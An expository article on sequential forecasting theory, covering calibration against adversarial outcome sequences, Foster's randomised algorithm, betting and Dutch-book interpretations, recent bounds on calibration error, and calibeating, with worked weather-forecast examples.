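# Calibration, no-regret learning and non-exploitability in repeated prediction and decision

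## The repeated prediction game and what it means to profit from a forecaster

Sequential prediction means forecasting the same kind of event repeatedly, learning each outcome before making the next forecast. The usual example is a weather service that states a chance of rain every evening. Statisticians normally assume something about how the outcomes arise, such as that the days are independent draws from one distribution, and derive good forecasts from that assumption. Since the 1950s, a second line of work, in game theory and later in computer science, has made no such assumption. The outcomes may follow any pattern or none, and an opponent who wants the forecasts to look bad may even choose them.

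Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, ask whether a forecast of 25% was wrong if it then rained. For a single day the question has no good answer, but a long record is easier to judge, and two properties of such a record dominate the literature. Calibration means, roughly, that it rained on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. No regret means that no single course of action, followed throughout, would have earned much more than the decisions actually taken. With the right method, a forecaster can achieve either property whatever the weather does. Each property guarantees that nobody who follows a certain kind of rule will do well at the forecaster's expense. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe this kind of forecasting as bookkeeping that corrects past errors, not as seeing the future.

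### One round of the game

The game has two players, Forecaster and Nature, and lasts T rounds. In each round, Forecaster states a probability p that an event, such as rain, will happen, and Nature, which stands for whatever produces the outcomes, determines whether it does. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

At the start of each round, both players know every earlier forecast and outcome. Many versions add new information about the round, such as today's air pressure. Forecaster then commits to a number or, as in *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2011), to a probability distribution over possible forecasts, such as "30% or 60%, each with chance one half". In that version, Nature picks the outcome before Forecaster draws the actual forecast from the distribution. Forecaster then sees the outcome, the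 forecast and outcome go into the record, and the next round begins.

A forecasting method is a function that takes any history and returns a distribution over forecasts. The method is deterministic if the distribution always puts all its weight on one number.

### What Nature may know

The weather service draws its forecast at random because Nature could otherwise use a simple trick, which Foster and Hart (2022) describe in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*. Suppose Nature sees the forecast before acting and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecast of 30% then brings rain and misses by 0.7, and a forecast of 60% brings a dry day and misses by 0.6. Every forecast misses by at least 0.5. All the misses at a given forecast go in the same direction, so they never cancel out, and calibration in the ordinary sense is impossible.

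Keeping the forecast secret does not help if the method is deterministic, since Nature can run the same calculation. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, points out that the result is strange. If the forecasting algorithm is computable, so is the weather chosen to contradict it, and some other algorithm could perfectly predict the weather that this one gets wrong every day.

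A hidden draw breaks the trick. Let Forecaster toss a coin each evening between 49% and 51%. Nature may know about the coin, and may have read Forecaster's entire program, but it has to choose rain or sun before the coin lands. It can no longer make it rain on just the 49% days. Whatever share of days it makes rainy, that share will come out about the same among the 49% days as among the 51% days, and Forecaster can move both numbers up or down as the record requires. So Nature may see the probabilities from which Forecaster draws the forecast, but not the forecast itself. (Some weaker guarantees survive even when Nature sees everything, and one of them appears below.)

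Models of Nature also differ in how much outcomes can depend on the past. An oblivious adversary fixes all T outcomes before the first round, while an adaptive adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the earlier rounds. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, calls the adaptive adversary a "rainmaker" who remembers all past weather and forecasts. Real weather does not respond to forecasts in any ordinary sense, but traffic does, because drivers read the traffic forecast and change their routes.

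The distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries hardly matters in the worst case if the forecasting method is deterministic, because Nature can work out every forecast before the first day and choose weather that contradicts each one. If Forecaster randomizes, an oblivious adversary cannot work out the forecasts in advance. An adaptive adversary is stronger because it can at least respond to the results of earlier randomization.

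### A probability as a price

To define profit, we add a bettor to the game and treat the forecast p as the price of a share that pays 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A bettor who buys one share gains 1 − p on a rainy day and loses p on a dry one, so the gain is y − p in either case. A bettor who buys s shares gains s(y − p). A negative s means selling, and Forecaster must be willing to buy or sell at price p.

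If the true chance of rain is p, the average gain from a share is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p, which is zero. If the true chance is r, a buyer gains r − p per share on average. Persistent profit at the stated prices is therefore a sign that the forecasts are wrong in some way the bettor has detected. But the formula s(y − p) does not involve a true chance, so we can add up gains and losses even when there is no true chance.

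There are two ways to score the bettor. The simpler is to limit the bettor to, say, one share per day and add up the gains. The other comes from game-theoretic probability, which bases probability on betting games. In *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018), the bettor, called Skeptic, starts with a capital of 1, and each round adds s(y − p) to it. Skeptic may reinvest winnings but must choose stakes so that the capital can never fall below zero, whatever the other players do. At a price of 0.40 and with a capital of 1, for example, Skeptic can buy at most 2.5 shares. The capital then measures how far Skeptic has discredited the forecasts, and turning 1 into 1,000 without ever risking debt is strong evidence against them.

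### Ten days of rain

The following table uses invented figures. Two bettors trade one share at a time. The first buys every day. The second sits out the first day, then buys after a rainy day and sells after a dry one.

| Day | Forecast (price) | Weather | Buys every day | Follows yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | rain | +0.40 | no trade |
| 2 | 0.40 | rain | +0.60 | buys, +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | rain | +0.40 | buys, +0.40 |
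| 4 | 0.60 | dry | −0.60 | buys, −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | dry | −0.40 | sells, +0.40 |
| 6 | 0.40 | dry | −0.40 | sells, +0.40 |
| 7 | 0.60 | rain | +0.40 | sells, −0.40 |
| 8 | 0.40 | rain | +0.60 | buys, +0.60 |
| 9 | 0.60 | dry | −0.60 | buys, −0.60 |
| 10 | 0.40 | dry | −0.40 | sells, +0.40 |
| Total | | | 0.00 | +1.20 |

The first bettor breaks even because the forecasts add up to five rainy days and it rained on five. A bettor who traded on the price alone would also have broken even, because it rained on three of the five days priced at 0.60 and two of the five priced at 0.40. The second bettor makes money because wet and dry days come in runs, which the forecasts don't reflect.

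The second bettor may have been lucky. If the true chances had been 0.60 and 0.40, the profit from nine such trades would have had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so a profit of 1.20 is unremarkable. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation if the same ten days repeat. Each further block adds 0.80 rather than 1.20, because the bettor now also trades on the first day of the block and loses 0.40 on it. After 1,000 days the profit is about 80, while luck alone would account for about 15. The important question is whether the profit grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

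A total is sublinear in the number of rounds T, written o(T), if the total divided by T goes to zero as T grows. For example, a profit of √T is sublinear. It is 10 after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. A guarantee that a bettor's profit is sublinear therefore still allows the total profit to grow without limit.

### Fixed strategies and hindsight

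Each bettor in the table follows a fixed strategy, a rule chosen before the game that determines each bet from whatever is visible in that round. The bets themselves can vary. The second bettor buys on some days and sells on others, but anyone who knew the rule could have made the same trades without asking. Foster and Vohra describe a family of such rules, which mark certain days based on the past, such as every even-numbered day or every day after a dry one. A rule may also use the current forecast, for example by marking only the even days on which it is below 50%.

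How much a betting rule earns depends on the pattern in the outcomes. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats dry, dry, rain, rain forever, with a constant forecast of 50%. Betting only on odd days, or only on even days, earns nothing in the long run, because it rains on half of the days in either set. Betting on rain after every two dry days earns 0.50 each time, once every four days.

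A set of fixed strategies is called a class, and a guarantee always applies to a particular class. An example from Perdomo and Recht shows how much the choice of class matters. The forecaster predicts 0 on the first day and then, on each later day, predicts the previous day's outcome with complete certainty. The sum of the forecasts therefore equals the sum of all the outcomes except the last. Someone who buys a share every day has a total profit equal to the last outcome, which is 0 or 1, and someone who sells every day breaks even or loses 1. Neither is ever more than one unit ahead, however long the game runs and whatever the outcomes, even if Nature sees each forecast before it acts.

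Now suppose Nature always does the opposite of the forecast. The forecasts run 0, 1, 0, 1 and the weather runs 1, 0, 1, 0, so every forecast is as wrong as it could be. The two constant bettors still make no profit on average, but a bettor who buys when the forecast is below 50% and sells otherwise gains one unit every day. A slightly more complicated strategy can therefore exploit forecasts that the two constant strategies cannot.

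No forecaster can be safe against every strategy at once because, as Foster and colleagues note, among all possible rules there is always one that happens to fit the sequence. Suppose the class contains every list of the form "buy on day 1, sell on day 2, sell on day 3", and a fair coin determines whether it rains each day. After T days, one list in the class has a buy on every rainy day and a sell on every dry day. That list would have gained 1 − p on each rainy day and p on each dry day, which under a fair coin averages one half per day, whatever the forecaster chose for p.

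The forecaster can do much better when the class of marking rules is restricted. Foster and colleagues prove that, for any finite class of rules that mark days, some randomised method keeps the average error on the marked days to order 1/√T with high probability against an adaptive Nature. Foster and Vohra report a result that covers every marking rule a computer program could carry out, but it holds only in the limit.

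All these comparisons are made in hindsight. After round T, we calculate what each strategy in the class would have earned on the outcomes that occurred, so nobody has to identify the good strategy beforehand. If Nature is oblivious, this calculation correctly gives what each strategy would have earned if it had been played, because the outcomes would have been the same.

Regret is harder to interpret when Nature is adaptive. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) emphasizes this problem for decisions, where a player chooses an action each round and suffers a loss. Had the player acted differently, the adversary would have responded differently, and the recorded losses would not have occurred. The usual comparison ignores this and evaluates other actions against the adversary's responses to the actions the player actually took. In one of the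 paper's examples, the adversary punishes a certain first move with the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the player does by then. With the punishment already in the record, no other action would have done better in hindsight, so the measured regret is zero. Yet a player who had opened differently would have lost nothing. This problem arises because the player's own moves shape the outcomes, so it does not affect a bettor who trades on paper, unnoticed by Forecaster and Nature.

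### The Dutch book

Philosophy has an older and stricter notion of being beaten, which doesn't require a record. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain today and 0.6 that it will not. They pay 50 cents for a bet that returns 1 dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that returns 1 dollar if it doesn't. The bets cost 1.10 dollars together and exactly one pays out, so the person loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

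The Dutch book theorem is the general result that if a person's betting prices violate the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those prices, called a Dutch book, on which one side is certain to lose. Kemeny and Lehman proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument based on the theorem goes back to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief that avoid Dutch books coherent.

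What this proves about rational belief is disputed. The person may simply refuse to bet, and the same incoherent prices would give them a sure gain if the bets were reversed. Also, someone who sets a price of 0.5 on a very complicated logical truth is exposed to a certain loss, but only to a bookie who knows that it is true. One response is to demand protection only against bettors whose rules a computer can carry out in a reasonable time.

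Forecaster easily avoids the Dutch book in the repeated game, because a single number p between 0 and 1 prices rain at p and dry weather at 1 − p, and the two prices add up to 1. A bettor also cannot build a sure profit over many days, since each day has a possible outcome that brings the bettor no profit (dry for a buyer, rain for a seller). But coherence protects only against bets that win in every possible weather, not against a rule that wins in the weather that actually comes. The constant forecast of 50%, for example, is coherent, but in the dry, dry, rain, rain weather it loses steadily to anyone who notices the pattern.

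The stronger demand requires Forecaster to produce a method that keeps the profit of every strategy in some class small, whatever the sequence of outcomes. How large the class can be depends on what "profit" means, which could be a steady gain at limited stakes, a starting capital that grows without bound, or a better result in hindsight than the decisions actually taken. It also depends on how much Nature sees and how much computing power each side has. The central question is then which classes of strategies Forecaster can be sure of holding to a small profit, and under which definition of profit.

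## Calibrated forecasts for an arbitrary sequence

Some bettors base their bets only on the price, which is the forecast. For example, one might buy a share whenever the forecast is 30% and otherwise not bet. Calibration protects Forecaster against all such bettors at once.

To define it exactly, let n(p) be the number of rounds in which Forecaster stated p, and r(p) the number of those rounds in which it rained. If p was the right number for those days, there should have been about p·n(p) rainy ones. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, define the calibration error after T rounds as the sum of the gaps over all the values that Forecaster used:

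$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{p} \left| r(p) - p \cdot n(p) \right|$$

Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if this sum is zero. A forecasting method is calibrated if its expected error, averaged over Forecaster's random draws, is sublinear in T whatever Nature does. In the ten-day example above, the error was zero. If it had rained on four of the five 0.60 days and one of the five 0.40 days, the error would have been |4 − 3| + |1 − 2| = 2. The total number of rainy days would still have matched the forecasts, but the absolute values stop a gap at one forecast from cancelling a gap at another.

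Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, illustrate the practical value of calibration with the example of a traveller who hears the weather forecast in a new city. Locals may have learned from experience how often it rains after a "70%" forecast. The traveller has no such experience, but if every city's forecasts are calibrated, a simple rule such as "take the umbrella above 70%" works everywhere.

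### A Bayesian's certainty and a sequence that defeats it

A. P. Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster is always sure of being calibrated if she forecasts from a probability distribution over all possible weather histories. Each evening she states the conditional probability of rain given the weather so far. Under her distribution, the gap y − p between the next outcome y and her forecast p has mean zero, whatever has happened up to then. Suppose she marks certain days by a rule that uses only the past, such as the days on which she says 30%. Each gap has a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so the sum of the gaps over k marked days has a standard deviation of at most √k/2. The average gap therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k). By a law of large numbers for sums of this kind, she assigns probability one to the average gap going to zero if the marked days never run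 out.

The probability in this theorem is the forecaster's own. Suppose she believes that the weather is a series of independent fair coin tosses, and it then rains every day. Each evening she forecasts a 50% chance of rain for the next day and is off by 0.5, although she was certain that such a sequence would not occur.

A cleverer prior does not remove the problem. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, trace the standard counterexample to separate 1985 papers by David Oakes and Dawid. As described above, it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. For a forecast value p below one half, it rained on all n(p) days, so the term for p is (1 − p)·n(p), which is more than n(p)/2. For a value of one half or more, it never rained, so the term is p·n(p), which is at least n(p)/2. The total error is therefore at least T/2 for every deterministic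 method and every T. Forecaster achieves this minimum by forecasting 50% every day.

The Bayesian's forecasts are a deterministic function of the past weather, so such a sequence exists for her too. The outcome on each day is one to which she gave a probability of at most one half, so she gave the first $T$ days together a probability of at most $2^{-T}$. She therefore gave the whole infinite sequence probability zero, and her failure on it does not contradict Dawid's theorem.

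### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that Forecaster wins this game if it may randomise. For every ε > 0, there is a randomised method whose expected calibration error is below εT once T is large enough, against every Nature, even an adaptive one that knows the method.

The hidden draw described earlier defeats the counterexample because Nature has to choose the weather before it knows the forecast. The draw needs to hide very little, since in Foster's (1999) *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Forecaster only ever draws between two neighbouring values on a fine grid, so "the randomization only hides the last digit of the forecast".

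The theorem has many proofs, and the one Sergiu Hart found in 1995 needs no algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) summarises its idea, which is that forecasting would be easy if Forecaster knew how Nature randomises. The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and allows only their midpoints as forecasts, so each player has finitely many plans in a game of T rounds. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. It implies that if Forecaster has a good reply to every randomised plan of Nature's, then a single randomised plan for Forecaster does equally well against all of them.

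So let Forecaster know Nature's plan. Each evening, Forecaster works out the chance of rain given the history and states the nearest midpoint. Errors then come from two sources:

- Rounding costs at most 1/(2m) a day, or T/(2m) in total.
- Luck makes the outcomes stray from their chances. Over n days with the same forecast, the average size of this deviation is at most √n/2. The sum over m forecast values is largest when each is used equally often, and it then comes to √(mT)/2.

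Both amounts are small compared with T if m is large and T is much larger than m. The minimax theorem then shows that the plan exists, but it gives no practical way to find it. With ten possible forecasts, there are $20^9$, or about 500 billion, possible histories before the tenth day, and a plan has to specify a forecast for each.

### Drawing between two neighbours

Foster's algorithm is simple enough to run by hand. It uses the same m midpoints, and Forecaster records how many times each has been used and on how many of those days it rained. A midpoint is balanced if it has not been used yet, or if the share of rainy days among its uses so far lies inside its interval. If the share is above the interval's upper edge, the midpoint is under-forecast, and its excess is the amount by which the number of rainy days exceeds the upper edge times the number of uses. If the share is below the lower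 edge, the midpoint is over-forecast, and its deficit is the amount by which the number of rainy days falls short of the lower edge times the number of uses.

If some value is balanced, Forecaster states it. Otherwise Forecaster looks for two neighbouring values, the lower with an excess e and the upper with a deficit d, and randomly states the lower with probability d/(d + e) or the upper with probability e/(d + e). Forecaster is therefore less likely to state the value with the larger imbalance.

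Such a pair always exists when no value is balanced. The lowest interval starts at 0, and the frequency of rain cannot be negative, so the lowest value can never have a deficit. Similarly, the highest interval ends at 1, so the highest value can never have an excess. The lowest value must therefore have an excess and the highest a deficit, so somewhere going up the grid, a value with an excess is followed directly by one with a deficit.

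Take m = 5, so the possible forecasts are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Nature comes as close as it can to the old trick by making it rain whenever the average of Forecaster's distribution is below 50%. Every value starts out balanced, and over the first five days Forecaster puts all its probability on 50%, 30%, 70%, 10% and 90% in turn. It rains on the days with forecasts of 30% and 10% and stays dry on the other three. By the sixth day, 10% and 30% have an excess and the other three values have a deficit. Forecaster now draws between the neighbours 30%, with an excess of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and 50%, with a deficit of 0.4 − 0 = 0.4.

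| Day | Excess at 30% | Deficit at 50% | Chance of 30% | Chance of 50% | Weather | Forecast drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | rain | 50% |
| 7 | 0.6 | balanced | 0 | 1 | dry | 50% |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | rain | 30% |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.86 | rain | 50% |

The draw on day 8 is unlucky and doubles the excess at 30%. The next day, Forecaster is less likely to draw 30% again. After nine days, it has rained on two of the four days with a forecast of 50%, and the calibration error is 3.9, of which 3.7 comes from the first five days.

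We bound the error by tracking the sum of the squares of all the excesses and deficits. When Forecaster states a balanced value, at most one new imbalance appears, of size at most 1, so the sum rises by at most 1. When Forecaster draws between neighbours, the day's outcome changes the imbalance a of the drawn value by x, and its square goes from a² to at most a² + 2ax + x², where x² is again at most 1.

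The middle term is zero on average, which is why Forecaster uses those particular probabilities. The two neighbouring intervals share an edge b. A rainy day raises the excess by 1 − b if Forecaster drew the lower value, and reduces the deficit by 1 − b if Forecaster drew the upper one. The expected values of ax in the two cases are

$$\frac{d}{d+e}\cdot e\,(1-b) \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{e}{d+e}\cdot d\,(1-b),$$

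and they cancel. On a dry day the same happens with b in place of 1 − b and the signs reversed. Nature therefore gains nothing on average from choosing one outcome over the other, and after T rounds the expected sum of squares is at most T.

Each value has at most one imbalance, and m numbers whose squares add up to T can add up to at most √(mT). To this we must add the distance from the edge of each interval to its midpoint, which is 1/(2m) per use and T/(2m) altogether. The expected calibration error is therefore at most

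$$\frac{T}{2m} + \sqrt{mT}.$$

Without the factor of 2, this is the usual bound T/m + √(mT). A finer grid reduces the first term but increases the second, because Forecaster has more records to keep in balance. The best choice is m = $T^{1/3}$, which gives an error of at most 1.5 · $T^{2/3}$. For 1,000 rounds and ten forecast values, the bound is 150, or 0.15 per round. For a million rounds and 100 values, it is 15,000, or 0.015 per round.

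Foster derived the result from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single one. The theorem gives the condition under which a player can make the average list approach a target set. Here the list contains the excesses and deficits, and the target set consists of the lists with no positive entries.

Foster and Hart later found a simpler version, which drops the intervals and compares the frequency of rain at each grid point with the grid point. On the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1, the expected error per round settles at 1/(2N) or less. No method restricted to this grid can guarantee a smaller error, because it could rain with probability 1/(2N) every day, and every available forecast is at least that far off. They suggest the word "backcasting" for all methods of this type, because new errors tend to offset past ones.

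### How small the error can be

The bound of order $T^{2/3}$, meaning at most a constant times $T^{2/3}$, goes back to Foster and Vohra, and nobody improved it for more than two decades. The best lower bound was of order √T. It comes from letting Nature toss a fair coin each day to decide whether it rains. If the forecaster always says 50%, the number of rainy days typically differs from T/2 by about 0.4√T, and no other way of forecasting the coin achieves a lower order.

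Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to $T^{0.528}$ in 2021 by studying a board game, which Dagan and colleagues later modified. The board is a row of $n$ empty cells, each representing a narrow range of probabilities. The first player, Nature, points to an empty cell, which represents announcing that the chance of rain lies in that range. The second player, Forecaster, must then write a plus or a minus in the cell. A plus means the forecast is a little too low, and a minus means it is a little too high.

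Before writing, the second player may erase minuses to the left of the cell and pluses to its right. Erasing a sign represents offsetting an earlier error. Suppose, for example, that forecasts of 60% have been too low and the chance of rain is now 40%. Forecasting 60% today is too high, which helps offset the earlier errors at 60%. The signs that remain at the end of the game represent errors that Forecaster had no chance to offset.

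Dagan and colleagues proved that results for either player in this game imply bounds on calibration error. If the first player could always preserve a fixed share of the signs after n rounds on n cells, the optimal calibration error would be of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the second player can limit the number of preserved signs to order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, some forecaster has calibration error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$.

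They then found such a strategy for the second player. It splits the board in half, splits each half again, and so on. The difficult case is when the first player uses both halves about equally. But when the first player moves from the left half to the right, the second player can erase every minus on the left, and can then tolerate writing more minuses and fewer pluses on the right. This saves a constant fraction at each level of the splitting, and over many levels the savings add up to a power of n.

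The same paper raises the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$ and shows that an oblivious adversary, which chooses the weather without seeing the forecasts, can force an error of that order. Qiao and Valiant's adversary had to respond to the forecasts.

Two gaps remained in the upper bound. One was that its proof, like Hart's, used the minimax theorem and so gave no usable algorithm. In July 2026, Zhang supplied one that runs the strategy on estimates of the chance of rain and adds a Blackwell-style correction for the errors in those estimates. The algorithm takes on the order of $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps, which is efficient in theory, but a game ten times as long takes more than 3,000 times as many steps.

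Dagan and colleagues also had not calculated how far below 2/3 the exponent was. Dai and Fishelson's preprint *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (October 2026) gives the first explicit figure, an error of order $T^{0.662942288}$. The proof simplifies the strategy for the board game and uses it more efficiently, but again relies on minimax. If we ignore constants, the improvement reduces the error after a million rounds by only about 5%. The best lower and upper bounds for a million rounds are about 1,800 and 9,500, so the true rate is still far from settled.

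### Distance to calibration and interval forecasts

Much of the difficulty comes from treating forecast values separately even when they are nearly equal. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give an extreme example. Suppose that over T days it rains on half of them and the forecast is always 50%, so the calibration error is zero. If we add a different tiny amount to each forecast, no two are equal, so the error is computed for each day separately and the total rises to about T/2.

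We can instead measure the distance from the forecasts p to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecasts. This distance is the smallest sum of |p − z| over all rounds, where z can be any list of forecasts that would have been perfectly calibrated on the actual weather. In the example the distance is tiny, because moving each forecast back to 50% makes the list perfectly calibrated.

With this measure, Forecaster no longer has to randomise. Suppose Forecaster alternates between 49% and 51%, and Nature makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. The calibration error is 0.51 per round, but the forecasts differ by just 0.01 per round from a constant forecast of 50%, which would have been perfectly calibrated. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic algorithm by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) that keeps the total distance over T rounds to at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence.

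Ji and Gu proved that no method can achieve a lower order than √T, even against an oblivious adversary. They developed some of the ideas for the proof with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. If Nature just tossed a fair coin, Forecaster could make up for a surplus of rain over the forecasts by forecasting slightly above 50% for a while, which hardly affects the distance. In their proof, Nature therefore raises the chance of rain as the surplus grows. To reduce the surplus, Forecaster then has to forecast even higher than the raised chance, which leaves a clear pattern of high forecasts being too high. If Forecaster lets the surplus grow instead, it eventually reaches √T/3, and from then on Nature makes it rain every day, so the surplus can never shrink. The same argument settles the rate for smooth calibration, a related measure that gives nearby forecasts similar weights.

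Gupta and Ramdas keep the original measure but allow Forecaster to state a narrow interval, such as "30% to 50%". A rainy day counts towards the record of the upper end, and a dry day towards the record of the lower end. Intervals must be narrow because a forecaster who could say "0% to 100%" would always be right. In betting terms, Forecaster quotes slightly different prices for buying and selling.

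This makes Foster's algorithm deterministic. On day 6 of the example, Forecaster would state both neighbours instead of drawing one. Rain would count towards 50%, where there has been too little rain, and a dry day would count towards 30%, where there has been too much. Either outcome reduces an existing imbalance, so no imbalance ever exceeds 1, and the total stays below m however long the game lasts. The error per round beyond a fixed tolerance therefore falls as 1/T. For randomised single forecasts it falls only as 1/√T, which Gupta and Ramdas proved is the best possible rate for such forecasts.

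### What calibration leaves out

All of these methods work without any knowledge of the weather, which suggests that calibration is a poor test of expertise. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that alternates daily between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

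The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, does distinguish between them. It is the average of (p − y)² over all days, and a lower score is better. To see how it relates to calibration, take all the days on which the forecast was p, and suppose it rained on a fraction f of them. The average squared miss on those days is

$$f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2 = (p-f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The first term on the right measures how wrong p was. The second is the variance of the weather within the group, which is zero if the days were all wet or all dry and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if they were evenly mixed. Averaging each term over all days splits the Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score uses squared gaps and the calibration error uses absolute gaps, but the per-round average of one goes to zero if and only if the other's does.

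| Forecasts on rainy and dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the last row is not calibrated, but has a much better Brier score than the calibrated one who always says 50%. The uncalibrated forecaster sorts the days perfectly into two groups but assigns the wrong probability to each. Those probabilities are easy to correct afterwards, but sorting the days requires knowledge of the weather.

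Sorting does not help if the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, since every way of grouping the days leaves a variance of about 0.25. Foster and Hart give an example where knowledge does help, a climate in which rain nearly always lasts for exactly two days. Someone who has noticed this can pick out days on which rain has a 90% chance of continuing or of stopping, and the variance in these groups is only 0.09.

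A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of skill. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart reproduce the record of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which had given a 10% chance to 107,962 outcomes, of which 9% happened. They argue that we should not be surprised to find calibration, since it is so easy to achieve, though they do not suggest that the site's forecasters deliberately offset past errors.

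### Calibeating

An expert who switched to Foster's algorithm would become calibrated but lose the benefit of their knowledge. Foster and Hart asked whether an expert can become calibrated without this loss. This is easy in hindsight. If it rained on 40% of the days for which the expert said 70%, we change each of those forecasts to 40%. The groups stay the same, so the refinement score does too, and the calibration score drops to zero. But the 40% figure is known only at the end.

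They define calibeating as achieving the same improvement while the game is still going on, which means beating the expert's Brier score by at least the expert's calibration score. In their method, the forecaster waits for the expert's forecast, then states the fraction of earlier days with that same forecast on which it rained. The first time the expert gives a particular forecast, the forecaster can state any number.

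The method works because forecasting with the average so far adds little error compared with knowing the final average in advance. Suppose the expert's forecasts within a group of n days are replaced by the average so far. Foster and Hart show that multiplying the squared error on the i-th day by 1 − 1/i and summing over the group gives exactly the sum of squared deviations from the final average. Not knowing the final average therefore adds 1/i times the squared error on the i-th day, for a total of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≤ ln n + 1. If the expert uses k different forecasts, the resulting Brier score exceeds the expert's refinement score by at most k(ln T + 1)/T. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if the expert and Nature conspire.

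For example, suppose the expert is the forecaster who says 75% and 25% in the alternating weather. The method has no relevant data on the first two days, so assume it gives 50% on both. From the third day, it gives 100% when the expert says 75% and 0% when the expert says 25%. After 1,000 days its Brier score is 0.0005, while the expert's is 0.0625. The general bound in this case is about 0.016.

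The method uses the expert's forecasts only to group the days, so they can be labels such as "a nice day" and "a red day" instead of numbers. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a later paper by Foster and Hart, keeps this general definition. However, the expert has to repeat forecasts often enough. If every forecast is different, each group contains a single day and the refinement score is zero, even if the expert knows nothing.

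The improved forecasts may themselves be uncalibrated, in which case someone could calibeat them. Foster and Hart avoid this by having Forecaster run a separate copy of a randomised calibration algorithm for each distinct forecast the expert uses. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, up to the fineness of the grid, and still calibeat the expert. However, the error term is larger and now grows with the number of distinct expert forecasts times the number of grid points.

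The method can calibeat each of several experts at once if we group the days by the combination of their forecasts, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five experts with ten possible forecasts each produce 100,000 groups, most of which will stay nearly empty for a very long time. Foster and Hart also give a more complicated procedure with a smaller error. According to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), earlier work left open the problem of extending the known guarantees to measures of accuracy other than the Brier score and the similar logarithmic score.

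## Betting against the forecasts

A bettor who looks only at the price follows a rule that assigns a stake σ(p) to every price p: +1 to buy a share, or −1 to sell one. In each round at that price, the bettor gains σ(p)(y − p). Over the n(p) rounds with price p, a buyer pays p·n(p) and receives r(p), the number of rainy days. The total profit over T rounds is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(p_t)(y_t-p_t)=\sum_p \sigma(p)\,\bigl(r(p)-p\cdot n(p)\bigr).$$

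We can choose the stake at each price separately. In hindsight, the best rule buys wherever r(p) is larger than p·n(p) and sells everywhere else. Each term then equals its absolute value, and the sum is the calibration error:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(p_t)(y_t-p_t)=\sum_p \bigl|r(p)-p\cdot n(p)\bigr|.$$

The calibration error therefore equals the largest profit any such rule could have made. Allowing stakes between −1 and +1 would not raise that profit, because each term in it is proportional to its stake.

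Suppose the forecast was 30% on 1,000 days and it rained on 420 of them. Someone who bought a share each day gained 0.70 on 420 days and lost 0.30 on 580 days, for a profit of 294 − 174 = 120. On another 1,000 days, the forecast was 70% and it rained on 580. Someone who sold a share on each of those days took in 700 and paid out 580, for a profit of another 120. The best price-based rule earns 240 in total, which is the calibration error. Buying on all 2,000 days would have earned nothing, because the forecasts add up to 1,000 rainy days and it rained on 1,000.

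If Forecaster randomises, the best rule in hindsight may depend on the random draws. The expected profit of a rule chosen before the game is at most the expected calibration error. Against Foster's algorithm with 100 forecast values, a price-based bettor can therefore expect to make at most 15,000 in a million rounds, or 0.015 per share.

### Bettors who also choose their days

Calibration does not protect against a bettor who also uses the weather record. In the ten-day example, the calibration error stays at zero however often the ten days repeat, but the bettor who bases each bet on the previous day's weather keeps making money.

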